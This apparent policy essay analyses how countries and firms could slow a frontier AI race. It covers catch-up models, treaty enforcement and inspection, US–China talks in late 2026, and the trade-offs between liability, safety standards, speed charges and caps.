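A country with a lead can slow down for a while without losing it. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader's discoveries. Copying is fast while the gap is wide but slows as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy.

If the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed, it catches a leader that has stopped after

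ln(1 + u)/δ months,

where δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, and u is how many times as much copying contributes as the follower's own research when the leader stops. With δ at 13.3 percent and u at 3.9, a leader six months ahead can stop for 12 months before the follower draws level. If the follower relied only on its own research, the leader would have just six.

Gan took the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and worked out how much copying would make the two figures consistent. Gan's model therefore shows how a short lead could allow a longer pause, but not that American laboratories have this much time.

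How the leader uses the time also matters. Gan estimates the chance that either country causes a catastrophe while the follower races at full speed.

| What the leader does | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Races too | 80% |
| Pauses for 12 months and continues safety research | 29% |
| Puts 5% of computing power into research and 25% into safety | 41% |
| Puts 2.5% into research and 5% into safety | 57% |
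| Uses only older models to help with research | 87% |
| Slows whenever the monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% |

The last two rules would make the leader safer if it had no rival. With a rival, they raise the overall risk because they slow the leader late in the takeoff, when its systems are most powerful, and the follower can then catch up with powerful systems of its own. Amodei has proposed a wait before a much more capable model is allowed to help improve its successors. This resembles the rule on older models, so he would need to consider when the wait slows development as well as how much. The best common rule for American laboratories alone cuts research to 0.06 percent of computing power and would let the follower overtake after about 13.6 months.

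All these figures rest on the large assumption that the danger ends in both countries as soon as one of them completes the takeoff, perhaps because the winner can protect everyone. Under that assumption, a 24-month pause by both countries lowers the chance of catastrophe to 7 percent. If the follower instead carries on until it finishes too, the chance is 79 percent.

### When a laggard takes more risks

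A change in the gap between two countries can also affect how carefully each behaves. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in a preliminary draft called *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states that learn about a dangerous technology over time. Each can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker and safer version, or wait. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1. Losing the race lowers a state's payoff by e, which represents the enmity between the two states and is less than 1.

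A simplified calculation shows why a laggard might gamble. Suppose it is sure to lose if it waits, but deploying now gives it a 30 percent chance of winning and a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster. With enmity at 0.5, its expected gain from winning is 0.15 and its expected loss from disaster is 0.05, so it deploys. With enmity at 0.2, the gain is 0.06 and the loss is 0.08, so it waits. A laggard with only a 2 percent chance of winning would wait even with enmity at 0.5.

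Stafford and colleagues find that a close race can be safer than an unequal one if enmity is high and the laggard's technology is fairly effective. Once the laggard catches up, it understands the technology better and can compete just as well with less risk. If enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is poor, the laggard holds back until it catches up, so an unequal race is safer. Greater enmity never lowers the risk in this model. A national rule that lets a rival draw level could thus make that rival more or less careful, depending on the level of enmity and how effective the rival's technology is.

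Sharing safety research with a rival can backfire too. In one example with low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if it carries less than about a 17 percent chance of disaster. Above about 20 percent, they can wait until neither is ahead and then deploy a weaker version. A small improvement in safety could therefore lead them to deploy a version they would otherwise have held back, though a large enough improvement would still reduce the risk.

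### Paying a laggard to leave the race

A leader could offer to share its technology with a laggard that stops competing. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar bargain, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and in return gain access to peaceful nuclear technology under inspection.

In the two-firm example, paying an equal rival to leave would cost at least 23.5, but buying out a weaker one is much cheaper. If each unit of speed cost the second firm 4 to develop instead of 1, it would need only 6.5 to leave. The leader would gain 25, and the chance of disaster would fall from 14.3 to 4.5 percent. This favours making the offer while the rival is still well behind.

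If the leader shares its research methods, the laggard can use them to re-enter the race. Sharing only access to finished systems that the leader still runs is safer, but the laggard then has to trust the leader to keep its promise after it has won. An agreement backed by inspections could protect the leader against re-entry more easily than it could protect the laggard against a broken promise.

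### Which remedies can cross a border

Governments can influence foreign developers by controlling access to their markets or to chips, or by signing a treaty.

| Remedy | How it could reach a foreign developer | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mandated tests | As a condition of selling in the country | Systems the developer never sells there |
| Strict liability | Lawsuits against firms with sales or assets in the country | Firms with nothing for a court to seize |
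| Corrective charge | A tax on exported chips or rented computing power | Chips made elsewhere |
| Speed cap | A treaty or, roughly, limits on chip supply | Progress from better methods, unless inspectors can see it |
| Safety subsidy | Publishing the research it pays for | Developers that don't use the research |
| Agreement among firms | Foreign firms can choose to join | Firms whose governments forbid it, and secret state projects |

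Conditions on market access work best against the dangers of products. The European Union's AI Act, for example, applies to developers outside Europe if they put models on the European market. But controlling sales does little to limit the pace of research, which a foreign laboratory can carry on at home.

Chip controls act on research more directly. In Gan's model, a follower that would catch up in 12 months takes 13.5 months if its own research slows by a quarter, and 14.9 months if it copies the leader at half the rate. Better security for research secrets may therefore delay the follower longer than chip controls would, although Gan does not compare the costs of these measures. The same secrecy would make it harder for laboratories to end the race at home by publishing their discoveries.

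The United States tightened its controls on 16 November to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* says the new rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies with headquarters in the United States. Such controls become less effective as China makes more of its own chips. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, which they may buy under licence, because China was developing competing chips. China also threatened countermeasures. If controls increase enmity, they could make a laggard more willing to gamble.

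### Why a treaty may not last

Only a treaty could directly impose the same speed cap on both countries. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) examines technical ways to enforce such a treaty through hardware, including chip tracking, on-site inspections and export controls. It does not cover legal and political obstacles or consumer chips.

In Gan's example of a treaty, a country gets 2.5 if both keep the pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other doesn't respond in time. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country resumes development and both get 1.0. A 32 percent chance of being caught in time is just enough to deter cheating, because the average payoff from cheating is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5. A country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time, so a treaty can meet this condition and still be quite risky.

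The treaty becomes harder to enforce over time, because computing power keeps growing while research is paused. A follower that began to cheat at the start would need 12 months to catch up, but one that began after two years of pause would need only 5.7. Inspectors would have to find violations faster, and after 18.9 months in this example, the cost of doing so would exceed what each country gains from the treaty. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the treaty impossible from the beginning. If both countries also promise the same amount of safety research, and inspectors can verify it, the treaty can last 25.5 months.

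Countries of similar strength have less time to respond. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months. At the original monitoring cost, the treaty would then fail from the start.

The dates also depend on how dangerous each country thinks a race would be. In Gan's takeoff scenario, where the risk is 80 percent, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than respond to a violation by racing, so its threat to race would not be credible. Safety research makes the threat credible after 6.1 months, but growing computing power ends the treaty at 10.4 months. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China, includes a five-year pause. A pause that long would need much cheaper monitoring, or limits on computing power as well as research.

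### US–China talks to the end of November 2026

The US and Chinese governments have agreed to cooperate on AI but have not announced any limit on how fast either may develop it. In September they set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents to each other, according to official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

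Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination on AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China promised greater cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but that the leaders announced no major breakthrough. Public reports do not make clear whether the new dialogue held its own session.

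The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding. The agreement might help prevent an accidental war, but it would not slow the race. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition", in which the United States "must stay ahead".

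Trump said that both countries wanted moderate safety regulations, but also that "whoever wins SI wins", as Frudd reports. SI is his administration's term for AI. If both governments believe that the winner takes everything, each has a strong reason to cheat on a pause. The incident channel would not reveal cheating, since each country chooses what to report. Shared testing methods would be more useful for a future treaty, because inspectors from both countries would need to agree on what to measure. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

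## Choosing between instruments and combining them

Even a government that could regulate every developer would have to choose a remedy without knowing exactly how dangerous the race is or how much each firm gains by winning it. Economists have long studied how to control accidents and pollution when regulators lack this kind of information, and many of their conclusions apply to AI.

### Liability or safety regulation

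*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four factors that decide whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the firm, so it works best when the firm knows more than the regulator. Frontier developers do know more about their systems, and according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), they also learn things earlier and have some knowledge that is hard to pass on even if the law requires them to share it. But a developer that knows its system well can still misjudge the chance of a disaster. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that the possible harms of AI are too unpredictable for liability to make developers take full account of them. Liability may even discourage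 developers from looking for dangers if a court could later use the findings against them. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls tort liability perverse in some respects and points out that society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks.

Liability is less suitable for the largest disasters because most developers would be unable to pay the damages. Victims may also be unable to prove who harmed them. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that courts sometimes cannot establish causation even in controlled medical settings, and predicts that they will be unable to do so for autonomous AI unless developers keep thorough records.

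These two weaknesses multiply. In Shavell's (1983) *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, a firm acts as if the harm were q × min(h, y), where q is the chance of a lawsuit, h is the harm and y is the firm's assets. If the harm is 300, the firm's assets are 150 and the chance of a lawsuit is one half, the firm takes only the care that a harm of 75 would warrant.

Liability is usually cheaper to run than inspection when accidents are rare, because courts act only after an accident, while inspectors must be paid every year. This matters less for frontier AI, since there are only a handful of companies to inspect.

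Shavell concluded that the law should directly constrain activities that seriously endanger health or the environment. The same reasoning suggests that regulation should be the main remedy for AI catastrophes, and that liability is better suited to accidents that victims can trace and developers can pay for. But none of the four factors measures what a firm gains by beating a rival. In the two-firm example, a developer that knew the risk, could pay for the harm and was certain to be sued would still go at two and a half times the efficient speed.

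### Using standards and liability together

Shavell's model also shows when a government should use both. Suppose a firm that spends x on care has an accident with probability 1/(1 + x). An accident would do harm of 100 at half of all firms and 4,900 at the other half. The regulator cannot tell the two kinds of firm apart, so it must set one standard for all.

| Rule | Safer firms spend | More dangerous firms spend | Average cost of care and accidents |
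|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient care | 9 | 69 | 79 |
| Standard of 49 | 49 | 49 | 99 |
| Liability, with a one in four chance of a lawsuit | 4 | 34 | 99 |
| Standard of 9 and the same liability | 9 | 34 | 96.5 |

Liability alone and a standard alone each cost 99. Together they cost less, and the best standard falls from 49 to 9, because liability already makes the dangerous firms do more than the standard requires. If the chance of a lawsuit were only one in ten, liability would bring the dangerous firms no higher than 21. Liability would then add nothing, and the regulator would do best to keep the standard at 49.

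AI catastrophes probably resemble the case with few lawsuits, so a government should not relax the standards meant to prevent them just because victims could sue. It has even less reason to relax a speed cap. In the two-firm example, if the regulator doubled the cap on the firms' total speed from 4 to 8 and relied on full liability to restrain them further, their total speed would rise to 8, since liability alone would hold them only to 10. Society's payoff would fall from 7.7 to 1.6.

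Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, give a different reason for using both liability and regulation. They assume that firms can always pay and that victims always sue, but that a firm doesn't know how much care a court will expect. When this uncertainty is great, a little more care hardly changes the chance that the court will find the firm negligent. A firm that takes efficient care may also expect to escape liability much of the time, so it has too little reason to prevent accidents. Their example of a new technology with an uncertain standard is genetic engineering, and the standard for AI is similarly uncertain. They find that a legal minimum level of care can correct the problem, and that it should be lower than if there were no liability. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment with the same title, treat part of this argument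 as a conjecture and complete it.

Standards can also make lawsuits more predictable. *Catastrophic Liability* suggests that courts may treat voluntary guidance, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency NIST, as evidence of what a reasonable developer does. A company's own public commitments may count in the same way. Promises that no regulator enforces could then matter in court, but cautious legal departments would have a reason to promise little.

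Ball would protect certified developers from lawsuits over misuse of their models, which makes protection from liability a reward for meeting standards. The protection would not cover violations of statutes or harm from a developer's own use of its models. Ball also considers a weaker version, in which courts would presume that a certified developer was not liable but victims could try to prove otherwise. Full protection removes the incentive to do more than the standard requires, so the standard itself would have to be high enough. The weaker version would keep some of that incentive.

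Legal scholars disagree about whether liability or regulation should lead. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, give tort law a supporting role, mainly to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the core problem, the risk that developers impose on others. This describes the hazard externality well, but liability leaves the contest incentive in place. Race models therefore support giving liability the smaller role, at least where speed is the main danger.

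### A charge or a speed cap

A government that decides to act before any accident can set a price or a quantity. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) showed that the two are equivalent if the regulator knows everything, because each quantity then has a price that produces it. They differ when the regulator must keep its choice for a while and firms' costs turn out to be different from what it expected.

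In Weitzman's model, the advantage of a price over a quantity is approximately

σ²(B″ + C″)/(2C″²)

Here σ² measures the regulator's uncertainty about marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. C″ is the slope of marginal cost, and B″ is the slope of marginal benefit, which is negative because each extra unit brings less benefit than the one before. A price is better than a quantity if marginal cost is steeper than marginal benefit, and worse if it is flatter.

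Giving up a unit of speed in an AI race avoids some harm but loses some progress. If each unit of speed adds about the same danger, the regulator can put a price on that danger and let firms decide how fast to go. If the danger rises sharply beyond some point, a small mistake in the price could be disastrous. Weitzman's example of such a point is a river that a little more pollution would make unfit for swimming.

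Weitzman assumes that a firm's costs are also society's costs. This is only partly true in a race, because the prize money a firm gives up by slowing down goes to its rival. If the prize turns out to be larger or smaller than expected, firms therefore change their speed even though the best speed for society stays the same.

Let X be total speed, and suppose the firms' private gain from one more unit of speed is 75/X instead of the 50/X the regulator expected. Total speed then rises from 4 to 6 under the charge of 10.5, but stays at 4 under a cap of 2 per firm. The table shows how much society loses compared with the efficient speed in three versions of this case.

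| What else is true | Efficient total speed | Loss with the charge | Loss with the cap | Loss with the charge and a looser cap of 2.5 per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society's gain from speed has not changed | 4 | 1.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Society's gain is also half as large again | 6 | 0 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Society's gain is also half as large again, and danger rises steeply | 4.5 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The cap is exactly right if only the prize has grown, and the charge is exactly right if the technology has become equally more valuable to everyone. In the last row, the harm from one more unit of speed is still 4 at a total speed of 4, but it grows with the cube of total speed. Under the charge, the firms then reach a total speed of 5.4, which does more damage than holding them at 4.

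The combination is not the best choice in any row of the table, but it never loses more than 0.7. The charge restrains firms when the regulator's estimates are right, and the cap limits the damage when firms want the prize much more than expected. Kolstad and colleagues cite a 1976 paper by Marc Roberts and Michael Spence that recommends a similar mixture of prices and quantities.

Several features of frontier AI favour a cap. Weitzman found that quantity limits do better than prices when marginal costs and marginal benefits tend to be high together. This seems likely in AI, because a breakthrough that makes it costlier for a firm to wait may also make its next system more dangerous. Prices have an advantage when many independent firms cause the same problem, since the firms that can cut back most cheaply then cut back the most. That advantage is small in frontier AI, where a few companies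 use similar technology.

A charge may also fail to produce a moderate speed. In Gan's nine-month takeoff, a laboratory may do best either at full speed or almost at a stop, so a small change in the charge could move it from one extreme to the other. An enforceable cap could hold it in between.

A cap has no such advantage if the regulator misjudges only the danger. If each unit of speed is twice as dangerous as the regulator thinks, and the firms know it, total speed is 3.7 with the charge and 4 with the cap, but the efficient speed is 2.2. Weitzman likewise found that uncertainty about benefits alone harms both approaches equally. He left out practical matters such as enforcement, which could favor either one. Inspectors may find it easier to check whether a training run stayed below a limit than to measure how much speed to tax.

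### Why two problems usually need two instruments

In 1952, the economist Jan Tinbergen argued that a government generally needs at least as many instruments as it has independent goals. A charge or a cap alone can bring the two firms to the efficient speed only because speed is all they choose. If they also choose whether to test their systems, one instrument is no longer enough.

The tests from the earlier sections halve the danger of each unit of speed and add 1 to its cost. They are worth having, and the efficient total speed with them is 5. The table assumes that firms can pay any damages they owe.

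| Remedy | Do the firms test? | Total speed | Chance of disaster | Society's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required tests | Yes | 20 | 10% | −20.1 |
| Full liability | Yes | 12.5 | 6.3% | 0.5 |
| Speed cap of 2 per firm | No | 4 | 4% | 7.7 |
| Full liability and a speed cap of 2.5 per firm | Yes | 5 | 2.5% | 12.2 |

Under full liability, a firm tests without being required to, because every 1 it spends on tests saves it 2 in expected damages. But it still goes too fast because it wants to win the prize. A speed cap prevents that but gives the firm no reason to test. Combining liability with the cap corrects both choices. If the firms could not pay damages, the government could get the same result by requiring the tests and keeping the cap.

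It seems sensible for policy to follow this example, using liability or a safety standard to control how dangerous each step forward is, and a cap or charge to control how quickly firms take those steps.

### When strong remedies overshoot together

Two remedies that each help on their own can overcorrect when combined. For example, a lottery for the prize and full liability together reduce total speed to 1.8, below the efficient 4, because each firm then ignores the benefits of its speed to others.

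| Combination | Total speed | Society's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery for the prize | 4.5 | 7.6 |
| Lottery and full liability | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Lottery and a charge of 10.5 | 0.7 | −10.2 |
| Full liability and a charge of 10.5 | 3.2 | 7.3 |
| Full liability and a speed cap of 2 per firm | 4 | 7.7 |

The right strength of a remedy depends on what is already in force. A lottery lowers the damages that produce the efficient speed from 1,050 per disaster to 25, far less than the harm a disaster does to others. A government that wanted to keep full damages could instead pay the firms for the benefits their progress brings to others.

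The effects of remedies that change incentives add up, but a cap on speed has no effect once firms want to go slower than the cap. A cap is therefore the safest remedy to add when a government is unsure how strongly its other remedies will work.

Overshooting cannot happen in this way in Gan's model, but only because the model leaves out customers' gains. Removing both the contest and the hazard externality therefore brings laboratories exactly to the pace of the common rule. The larger customers' gains are, the more carefully a government needs to combine strong remedies. Excessive caution is not yet the more likely mistake, because no general speed limit is in force and damages could not cover a catastrophe.

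### How a law could support an agreement among firms

An agreement to slow down fails if developers can cheat for a long time before their rivals notice. A law can shorten that time, for example by requiring each developer to publish its limit, admit inspectors and report any breach to the other parties. It can also impose fines on developers that exceed their limits.

In the earlier repeated race, the two firms agreed to a total speed of 6 and threatened to race forever if either broke the agreement. The table shows how patient they must be to keep it if a firm that breaks it pays a fine of 10 in every period until the other firm responds.

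| What the law provides | Periods before the rival responds | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0.84 |
| Fines | 4 | 0.70 |
| Inspections | 1 | 0.49 |
| Both | 1 | 0.24 |

A fine of 10 would not by itself deter a firm from cheating, since cheating brings in about 15 per period. But combined with the threat of renewed racing, it makes the agreement much easier to sustain. Fines also help when a firm may soon win decisively. With inspections and a 50 percent chance of a decisive win in each period, they lower the discount factor needed to sustain the agreement from 0.98 to 0.49.

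A safety law can make an agreement harder to sustain. If the law requires the tests described above, a race becomes less damaging to the firms, and each would earn 38.0 from it instead of 32.5. The threat of a race then deters them less from breaking the agreement, and the discount factor they need with inspections rises from 0.49 to 0.54. The effect is small, but a government should not assume that making a race safer will also slow it down.

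A government could also use the firms' threats to hold them to a lower speed than they would choose themselves. The firms are more tempted to break the efficient limit of 4 than their own limit of 6, so with inspections alone they would need a discount factor of at least 0.59 to keep the lower limit. A fine of 10 would reduce that to 0.43, making the efficient limit easier to keep than their own limit would be without fines.
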